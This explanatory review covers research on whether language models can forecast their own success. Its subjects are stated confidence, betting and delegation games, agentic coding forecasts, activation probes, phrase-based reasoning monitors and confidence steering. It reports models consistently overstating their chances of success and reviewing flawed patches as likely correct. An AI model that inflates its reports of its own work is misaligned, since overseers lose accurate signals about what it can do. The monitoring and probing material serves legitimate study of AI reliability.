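Frontier models sometimes report that they have failed. A clear example involves the sum-product conjecture, which is about the results of adding and multiplying every pair of numbers in a set. It held that any large set must have close to the maximum possible number of different sums or different products. The numbers from 1 to 100, for instance, have only 199 different sums but many more products, while the reverse is true of powers of 2. Four mathematicians disproved the conjecture for the real numbers in 2026.

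In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) tested whether a model released before the conjecture was disproved could find a disproof without web access. Each of eight trials had three rounds: planning, writing the proof, and reviewing it. Seven trials produced correct proofs. In the other, trial 2, the model said its argument was incomplete and identified the gap.

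| Thinking tokens | Average of the seven successes | Trial 1 (success) | Trial 2 (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 62,500 | 70,500 | 61,800 |
| Writing the proof | 45,300 | 71,600 | 64,000 |
| Review | 17,400 | 19,800 | 56,400 |
| Total | 125,300 | 162,000 | 182,200 |

Trials 1 and 2 both started with a plan that went in the wrong direction. In trial 1, the model found a workable approach while writing the proof. In trial 2, it was still looking for one during the review, which used almost three times as many tokens as any successful review. A limit of 21,000 tokens on the review would have stopped trial 2 without affecting the other seven trials, but nobody could have chosen that number before seeing the results.

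The model reported the gap only after using more tokens than in any other trial, so this shows honesty about a failure, not early recognition of it. The prompts also made honesty easier. The first asked the model to state each remaining gap precisely and judge whether it could be closed, and the last asked it to look for errors in its own proof. DeepSeek V4 Pro also recognized in its working that it was failing, but its task required a finished function. Because the models and problems were different, the comparison can't show how much the prompts mattered. Running the same model on the same problem, with and without a request to list gaps, would test this directly.

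## Asking a model in advance whether it will succeed

Before a model starts a problem, an operator can ask how likely it is to succeed, then compare the answer with the result of an attempt. Asking takes few tokens, so even a rough answer could prevent a long attempt that was going to fail. In most experiments since 2022, models gave estimates that were much too high, but they ranked problems by their likelihood of success somewhat better than random guessing would.

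### Judging an answer and predicting one

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of self-assessment. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true when shown the question and that answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer.

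P(IK) and in-advance confidence are both judgments about a particular model, whereas P(True) is a judgment about the world, because an answer is right or wrong no matter who wrote it.

The researchers trained models to predict P(IK). Each model answered every training question 30 times, and the target was the share it got right. The table gives AUROC for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Neither version trained on the school mathematics problems.

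| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passages and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's ability to rank questions by its chance of success carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, its estimates on other tasks were mostly too low. The estimates still responded sensibly to new information. The model's estimated chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the subject.

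### Predictions on 1,140 programming tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic without extra training. Each model read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and gave a percentage chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. The model then attempted every task separately.

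Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, and most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, and their rankings also seemed to improve. The Meta and OpenAI models showed no such trend.

The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before stating its chances of success. The test therefore measured snap judgments. A reasoning model with its usual settings might give more accurate estimates, but they would be based partly on having tried the problem.

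The models in the original group all solved the same 271 tasks and all failed the same 193. That leaves 676 tasks, or 59%, that some models solved and others didn't. To predict the results on those, a model needs more than an estimate of how hard each task is in general.

### The nine-contract game

In their next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code, and could decline a contract at no cost. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, with access to all its earlier contracts and their results.

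Half of the contracts were solvable. The researchers used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so a model couldn't gain by guessing a pattern. The expected profit per contract is:

(share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted) / 2

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. Perfect judgment earns $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over nine.

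Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first but had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth. Its profits rose, although its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and it got no better at ranking the contracts. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model remained overconfident, even when it could see a record of failures.

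A model can earn more profit without ranking contracts any better if it applies a stricter threshold to the same estimates. Suppose it gives every contract either a 90% or a 70% chance of success, and gives 90% to seven in ten of the solvable contracts and three in ten of the unsolvable ones. If it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it accepts only those at 90%, it earns (0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = $0.20 per contract offered.

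### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. In each group, they looked for the threshold in the model's estimated chance of success that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions. A model that estimates an 85% chance of success and accepts is acting reasonably on its estimate, so if its real chance is 50%, the fault is in the estimate.

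The thresholds also give a measure of caution. At the threshold p, a rational agent with w dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u(w) is the value the agent places on having w dollars. An agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 50%. To an agent with a threshold of 75%, losing a dollar matters three times as much as winning one. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were risk-averse in this sense.

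They also report that u always rises with w, as it should for a rational agent. That adds no evidence, because the equation guarantees it for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The thresholds' good fit is better evidence, but a threshold will fit almost any model that accepts nearly everything. The models also wrote each decision straight after the percentage, which may have made the two more likely to agree.

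A model might set a high threshold because it has learned that its stated chances are inflated, rather than because it is averse to risk. For example, it might require a stated 80% because it succeeds only about 50% of the time when it states 80%. We can't tell from the game which explanation is right. In both cases the stated chances are too high, and an operator shouldn't take them literally.

### Longer tasks and finished work

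A model might predict its success more accurately once it has started a task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in real software. Ten models had up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they got better at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Their ranking later became worse than at the start, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The limit of 70 calls rarely mattered, so the experiment measured whether models could predict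 failure in general and provides little evidence about whether they can recognize a shortage of budget.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted the task, and another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the software but not run or change it. Afterwards, a new estimating agent reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).

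| Model | Actual success | Average prediction, finished patch | AUROC, before the attempt | AUROC, finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's predictions before the attempt were even higher than those for the finished patch. They averaged 99%, which left little room to distinguish one task from another.

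All three models ranked the tasks slightly worse after seeing the patch, but with only 100 tasks, those differences could be chance. In one example, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent saw a plausible patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. Before the attempt, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

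Judging finished work is sometimes easier. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step while searching the web to answer difficult questions. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. Finished searches may be easier to judge than software patches because a search either turns up a page that fits all the clues or doesn't, while a patch can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer can't see.

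### Results from late 2026

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three open-weight models on tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal, running each model 32 times per task. The predicted success rates below are the actual rates plus the overconfidence that the researchers report.

| Model | TBLite, actual | TBLite, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted |
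|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The much larger GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, but its predictions were still 13 to 15 percentage points too high. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. Each model's error was similar on the two benchmarks, so an operator could use results from one to correct most of the error on the other. For example, subtracting 38 points from Qwen's predictions on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would leave an average error of 3 points.

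Predictions about research mathematics were further off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model settled nine of these, which is an impressive mathematical result, but its 10.3% success rate was far below its average prediction of 61.7%.

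| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The AUROC was 0.71, so the ranking was still useful. The 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or higher included four of its nine successes. Someone with time for only a fifth of the list would have done well to choose those 17, although they would have missed the other five successes.

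The AUROC is uncertain because the nine successes include a group of three related problems and a related pair, so they count as about six independent results. The size of the overconfidence also partly reflects how the researchers built the list. A model that picks the problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it overrates, so the overconfidence might be smaller on problems someone else chose.

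### Other ways to ask

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their answers to 38 kinds of task on several scales, including confidence, ability and the effort required. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. Effort worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability worked best on recall, where a fact can be obscure but take no effort to state.

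The models gave those ratings after answering. In a separate test, they considered one of the qualities before deciding whether to answer or abstain. The table gives selective accuracy on the harder tasks:

| Model | Had to answer | Could abstain | Considered confidence first | Considered effort first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
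| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

Considering effort helped Claude but made little difference to most of the other models. Claude's gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions it answered. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of failures that the model avoided. Claude's F1 score rose from 0.32 to 0.59. But a model with Claude's accuracy that abstained on every question would score 0.84, so a higher F1 score doesn't prove better judgment.

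A model asked to compare problems doesn't have to state its chance of success as a percentage. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to sort groups of four exam questions by how hard they would find them. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong, with ties broken by the number of tokens it used. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning ones (68.3% and 68.7%).

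The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so token counts determined the order of roughly four pairs in five. The test therefore mostly measures the ability to predict token use, a separate skill from predicting success.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a delegate game instead of asking models to assess themselves. The game shows a model how well a teammate did on earlier questions. The model then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible, so a model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

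Many models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured how strongly a model's decisions correlated with whether it had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, after controlling for visible features such as topic and length. The partial correlation was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models tended to do better, but the newest one tested dated from August 2025.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat both simple strategies (answering every question and delegating every question). It gained 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a poor score in this game doesn't always mean poor self-knowledge.

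### Where the estimates come from

A model could usefully estimate its chance of success from having learned which questions people or language models generally find hard, from its own record on similar problems, or from something about its own state, such as how strongly it favours one answer. General difficulty is enough to flag a famous unsolved problem, but it doesn't help an operator choose between two models.

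There is strong evidence that models' predictions of success reflect how difficult a problem is in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

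Moran and Whiting then looked at cases where one model predicted it could solve a problem and another predicted it couldn't. If models can predict their own success, the one that answered yes should do better. It hardly ever did better than the two models' overall success rates would suggest. Yes-or-no answers could, however, hide small differences that a percentage would show.

One terminal task from Suvarna and colleagues' study is a good example of the problem. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, yet both had predicted an 88% chance of success. (The researchers picked it as an illustration. In their other example, the two models' predictions differed widely and in the right direction.)

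Ackerman also found that models relied on a question's general difficulty when deciding whether to delegate it, and sometimes misjudged that difficulty. He asked some models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. That estimate, combined with the question's visible features, often predicted which questions a model would delegate at least as well as the model's own earlier results did. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those.

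The solvable contracts in the contract game were tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable ones were tasks that they had all failed. A model could therefore win by judging only how hard a task is for models in general, so its profits are no evidence that it knows how its own abilities differ from those of other models.

Familiar wording may also mislead models. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that models reversed their judgments of whether a task was feasible in over 45% of cases after small changes to the task. The paper attributes this to memorized solutions, which make a model confident about problems that resemble ones it has seen. Some of the reversals could also be ordinary inconsistency.

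A model's own record is harder for it to use because it has no memory of past attempts unless its training or prompt supplies one. In the contract game, the prompt included a short record, which made some models more cautious but did little to help most of them tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail.

There is some evidence that models also use their own state. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text, then compared their P(IK) estimates on trivia questions that only one of them could answer:

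| | Questions only A answers correctly | Questions only B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average estimate | 46% | 41% |
| Model B's average estimate | 41% | 48% |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer itself. General difficulty can't explain that pattern, but the gap is only five to seven points, and these models had special training. Ackerman found a similar hint in models without that training. The more evenly a model had spread its probability across the possible answers in the earlier test, the more likely it was to delegate, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models give lower effort ratings for the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend partly on the model. Researchers can also look for such a signal directly by training probes on a model's internal activations.

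Reasoning models can also try the problem before predicting whether they will succeed. Moran and Whiting found that this explained an apparent exception in mathematics, where confidence had seemed to reflect individual ability. The reasoning models were working on the problems when asked whether they could solve them. Moran and Whiting excluded this from their definition of self-knowledge, but it may still be useful to an operator. Solvers for logic problems also become more predictable after a short trial run. The trial uses part of the token budget, though.

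### Estimates that are too low

Most errors in these studies are overconfident. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions for successful attempts put it below 30%. But Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident three-quarters of the way through its tasks, when its average prediction was 17% and its actual success rate was 27%. Its low predictions weren't a useful warning of failure either, because its AUROC at that point was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

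Underconfidence can do as much harm as overconfidence. In the contract game, a model with a 60% chance of success that estimates 40% would decline and give up an expected $0.20, while a model with a 40% chance that estimates 60% would accept and lose an expected $0.20. Underconfidence is much harder to notice because a declined problem leaves no failure to count and no evidence that the model could have solved it.

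Old training text may make models underconfident. Most of the text about language models in a model's training data predates that model, so it describes weaker systems. Training text can also describe problems as open or out of reach when AI has since solved them. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro disproved the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers. A model that judged its chances by the conjecture's reputation would probably have declined to try.

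In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra relied on outdated information when it listed five conjectures as open that other people had already settled in published work. This is a mistake about mathematics rather than the model's own ability, but it could still lead a model to decline a problem whose solution it could look up, or to use a large compute budget finding the solution again. The study couldn't detect underconfidence, because it included only problems that the model rated at 50% or higher.

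None of these experiments measures how much old text lowers a model's estimates, and the general overconfidence suggests that other influences are stronger. There is some evidence that a model's estimates don't rise when its ability does. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, solved 13 percentage points more of the TBLite tasks than Qwen did, but its average prediction was about 3 points lower. Because Qwen was so overconfident, these changes brought the average prediction closer to the actual success rate. The same failure to update would make predictions less accurate in a model that had started out underconfident.

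An operator could test a model's forecasts directly by asking it to estimate its chance of success with and without an up-to-date record of its results, given the tools and budget it will actually have. The operator could also have the model attempt a random sample of the problems it rates as hopeless, since its successes would show how much it underestimates its abilities.

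## Reading likely success from a model's internal state

A model's stated chance of success may leave out information that is present in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. Researchers look for that information by training probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations whether the model will succeed. Before the model has written any tokens, probes can rank problems by likely success well above chance. It is harder to tell whether probes detect something about the model or only about the question, and whether the model itself uses the same information.

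### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each list has 4,096 numbers. The lists at the end of the prompt reflect the whole question, because each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built probes for mathematics and programming problems as follows:

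1. The model attempts each problem at least five times. The researchers label the problem with the result, such as whether the most common of five answers was right.
2. They run the question through the model again, stop before the first output token, and save the activations from each layer at the last few positions.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list. If h is the list and w the weights, the estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)), where w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.
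4. They pick the best layer and position on a separate set of problems, use the same set to calibrate the estimates, and test the finished probe once on new problems.

A prediction then takes one pass over the question and no output tokens. Collecting the labels takes far more computation, because it requires thousands of full attempts. The operator also needs access to the activations, which companies don't normally give to customers who use a model over the internet.

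### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues first asked what kind of difficulty the activations reflect. They used problems from the AMC, a set of American school mathematics competitions, because students' results give each problem a human difficulty score. They trained some probes to predict that score and others to predict the model's own success rate. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order matches the real one exactly and 0 means the two are unrelated. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with three effort settings.

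| Predictor | Human difficulty | Success rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Success rate, GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Success rate, GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Which words the problem uses | 0.72–0.74 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Number of words | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The probes beat both baselines in every case, but word count is a weak baseline. A simple classifier that uses only which words a problem contains comes much closer to the probes, especially on human difficulty. It also comes close on programming problems. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 and the word classifier had 0.84. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.88 for a probe and 0.66 for prompt length, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the wording alone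 would have predicted.

Human difficulty may be easier to predict partly because the scores are more precise. They come from large numbers of students, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from five attempts per problem. But the Qwen figures come from 50 attempts and are still well below 0.83, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

The probes also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human scores did, at every effort setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty. The result shows that the probes aren't just recovering what students find hard. But different problems may be hard for language models in general, and the probes could be recovering that shared difficulty, which Moran and Whiting found models' stated predictions mostly track. A better test would check whether a probe on one model's activations predicts that model's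 successes better than it predicts another's.

### Why longer reasoning may be harder to predict

For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy on MATH, a large set of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The lower average alone doesn't show that probes work poorly on reasoning models, because it combines three very different tests. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report the separate scores. The AMC results in the last row aren't part of the average.

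| Test | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the 0.38 depends entirely on where the probe ranked the two the model failed. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.68 on the same 30 problems. Using MATH-trained probes for the AIME row would make the average 0.74 at both low and high effort.

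The AMC result is much better evidence of a decline because it covers nearly 3,000 problems. But the word classifier's AUROC also fell there, from 0.69 to 0.63, so part of the decline is unrelated to the activations and occurred because the outcome became harder to predict from the question.

That would make sense, because a probe that uses only the question has no access to what happens during the attempt. For example, the three attempts to factor 2019^8 + 1 had the same prompt and three different outcomes, so no probe on the prompt could have distinguished them. Such a probe could at most estimate the success rate, which becomes less informative if more thinking brings the rates of different problems closer together.

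Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A probe that predicted every success rate exactly would have an AUROC of 0.95. Now suppose longer reasoning raises the rates to 98% and 70%. A probe that predicted these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.76, because the harder problems now produce many successes as well as most of the failures. The probe's predictions are still exact, but more of the outcome now depends on whether the model finds a good approach or catches a slip during the attempt. Researchers can also apply probes at every token of the attempt, when some of that information is available.

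Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that longer reasoning leaves the signal in the activations, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. They cite a small neural network that averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, so its whole advantage came from AIME, and therefore from the same two failed problems.

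They also found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it solved them reliably. This is another reason not to treat a long attempt as a sign of failure.

### Using probes to choose a model

An operator with several models can use probes to send each problem to the most suitable one. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. For each problem, their router picks the option with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the probe's estimate of success, c is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. These are results on the MATH test problems:

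| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, always high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, always medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0.6 | 90.2% | $7.02 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options will succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the most accurate option at about 70% lower cost. But using medium effort for every problem would save slightly more and lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The router with λ = 0.1 was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than medium effort and cost 7% more. The router is more useful at its cheaper settings, where it cost 40% less than medium effort and was 1.2 points less accurate. On AIME 2025, it matched the best option at about 35% lower cost, though the test had only 30 problems. On GSM8K, always using one of the small models was as good as routing.

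The last row of the MATH table shows how much the router could gain from better probes. With perfect predictions, it would be more accurate than any single option and cost about half as much as medium effort.

### Testing a 98% separation

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Self-Awareness of Large Reasoning Models' Capability Boundaries*, report far more accurate predictions. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 120 competition mathematics problems, about 1,500 problems from GSM8K, and about 1,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions in many subjects. They called a question solvable if the model's one attempt was right. Using the activations at the last token of the question, linear classifiers separated solvable from unsolvable questions with 97% to 99% accuracy.

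The choice of questions makes this result much less impressive than it sounds. The models got more than 90% of the GSM8K problems right and less than 10% of the HLE questions. Labeling every GSM8K problem solvable and every HLE question unsolvable would therefore be correct more than 90% of the time on those 3,000 questions. Because the researchers mixed the benchmarks before splitting them at random into training and test questions, their classifier could learn to do this just by distinguishing school word problems from expert questions, without detecting anything about what a particular model can do.

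*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of such experiments. A classifier can succeed by detecting a question's topic (if the model is good at science and bad at history) or its format (if multiple-choice questions are easier to guess). Seo and colleagues found that existing predictors rely heavily on these shortcuts, which stop working on new kinds of questions. They propose subtracting the score that the shortcuts could achieve alone and attributing only the rest to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On Zhang and colleagues' mixture, that would leave at most about 8 of the 98 points.

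In one of several checks, Zhang and colleagues used strictly separate data for training, tuning and testing, and accuracy was still 97.8%. This rules out tuning on the test questions as the explanation for the high accuracy, but all three sets contained the same mixture.

The researchers also trained a classifier whose only input was the benchmark each question came from, and it was right just 63% to 67% of the time. But the models' scores on GSM8K and HLE imply that it should have been right over 90% of the time, so the researchers may have run this check on a different set of questions. Unless someone explains the difference, the check can't rule out the shortcut.

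The most useful check was to train and test the classifier within a single benchmark, with equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable questions. Accuracy was 89% to 96% on HLE and 70% to 89% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. So the activations contain information beyond which benchmark a question came from. But the models solved few HLE questions and failed few GSM8K problems, so each test set could have had only about 60 questions. HLE also mixes subjects and question formats, so the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe could still have helped the classifier.

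Classifiers trained on HLE flagged 90% to 100% of the GSM8K and AIME problems that the models failed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many solvable problems they also flagged, which matters because a classifier that flagged every problem would score 100%.

The 98% is best read as a measure of how well a classifier can sort a mixture that is unusually easy to sort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated a model's own limits from general difficulty. An operator may not need that separation, because general difficulty is also a good reason to decline a problem, as long as the probe keeps working on the problems that users bring. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia that also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. According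 to Lugoloobi and colleagues, those probes were much weaker on GSM8K, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7.

### Watching for phrases of doubt

Zhang and colleagues' other method needs only the text of a model's reasoning. On the competition problems, whenever phrases of doubt outnumbered confident ones near the end of the reasoning, the final answer was wrong for all four models. Confident phrases were less reliable predictors, since the answers that followed them were right 80% to 98% of the time.

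To turn this into a monitor, the researchers collected confident phrases, such as "exactly" and "no mistake", and doubtful ones, such as "wait", "guess" and "I'm stuck", and kept those that best predicted whether an answer would be right. They divided each chain of reasoning into 50 stages and counted both kinds of phrase in each. If doubtful phrases outnumbered confident ones in more than a set share of the stages so far, the monitor flagged the problem as too hard. The signal appeared early, within the first 2% of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B. However, a chain's total length isn't known until it ends, so a live monitor couldn't locate the 2% mark and would have to use stages of a fixed number of tokens.

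When this monitor flags a problem, the software stops the model and asks it to briefly outline a possible approach. A second monitor uses the classifier on the activations and, before the reasoning starts, makes the response begin with an admission that the problem is too hard. The table gives the better monitor for each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Better monitor | Tokens saved on failed questions | Tokens saved on all questions | Change in accuracy |
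|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Phrases | 62.7% | 20.8% | None |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Activations | 69.7% | 16.4% | −3.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Activations | 86.2% | 42.4% | −0.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | Activations | 93.6% | 27.9% | None |

Zhang and colleagues' headline saving of 62.7% to 93.6% covers only the questions that the models got wrong. An operator pays for every question, so the relevant saving is 16% to 42%. That would still be worthwhile, but the accuracy figures must come from runs with a higher token limit. R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B used an average of 4,030 tokens per question under a limit of 4,096, so nearly every attempt must have approached or reached the limit, and the model could hardly have solved 77% of the questions that way.

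The phrase monitor's results also look too good. For three of the four models, it caught every failure and stopped no attempt that would have succeeded, but its accuracy averaged about 85% when the researchers tested it on separate data. If a model can solve 75 of 100 problems and the monitor misjudges 15% of both the solvable and the unsolvable ones, the monitor would stop about 21 hopeless attempts, but also about 11 that would have succeeded.

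None of the models admitted defeat on any question they failed, even when told that they could. When asked to check its finished answers, GPT-OSS-20B caught 46% of the wrong ones but also rejected 57% of the right ones.

### Changing confidence to see whether a model abstains

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether confidence affects behaviour, researchers have to change the confidence and see whether the behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with factual multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

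They first measured how confident each model was when it had to answer, using the probability it gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, mostly those on which it had been less confident. Its earlier confidence predicted these decisions far better than the question's general difficulty did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

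For the causal test, they used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They averaged its activations separately over 25 questions it had answered confidently and 25 it had answered hesitantly, all correctly, and subtracted the hesitant average from the confident one. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident.

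| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Without the intervention, the model abstained on 28% of questions. The intervention clearly controls whether Gemma answers, but it is less clear that it does so by changing the model's estimate of being right. Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions into confident and hesitant by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they added was partly a measure of the tendency to abstain. Their estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence has the same problem, because they counted a lower probability of abstaining as part of that shift.

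Whatever the signal is, it predicted correctness poorly. A probe on the activations at that point had an AUROC of only 0.59 for predicting whether Gemma would be right. A model can therefore act consistently on its confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions, much as the models in the contract game made sensible decisions from bad estimates.

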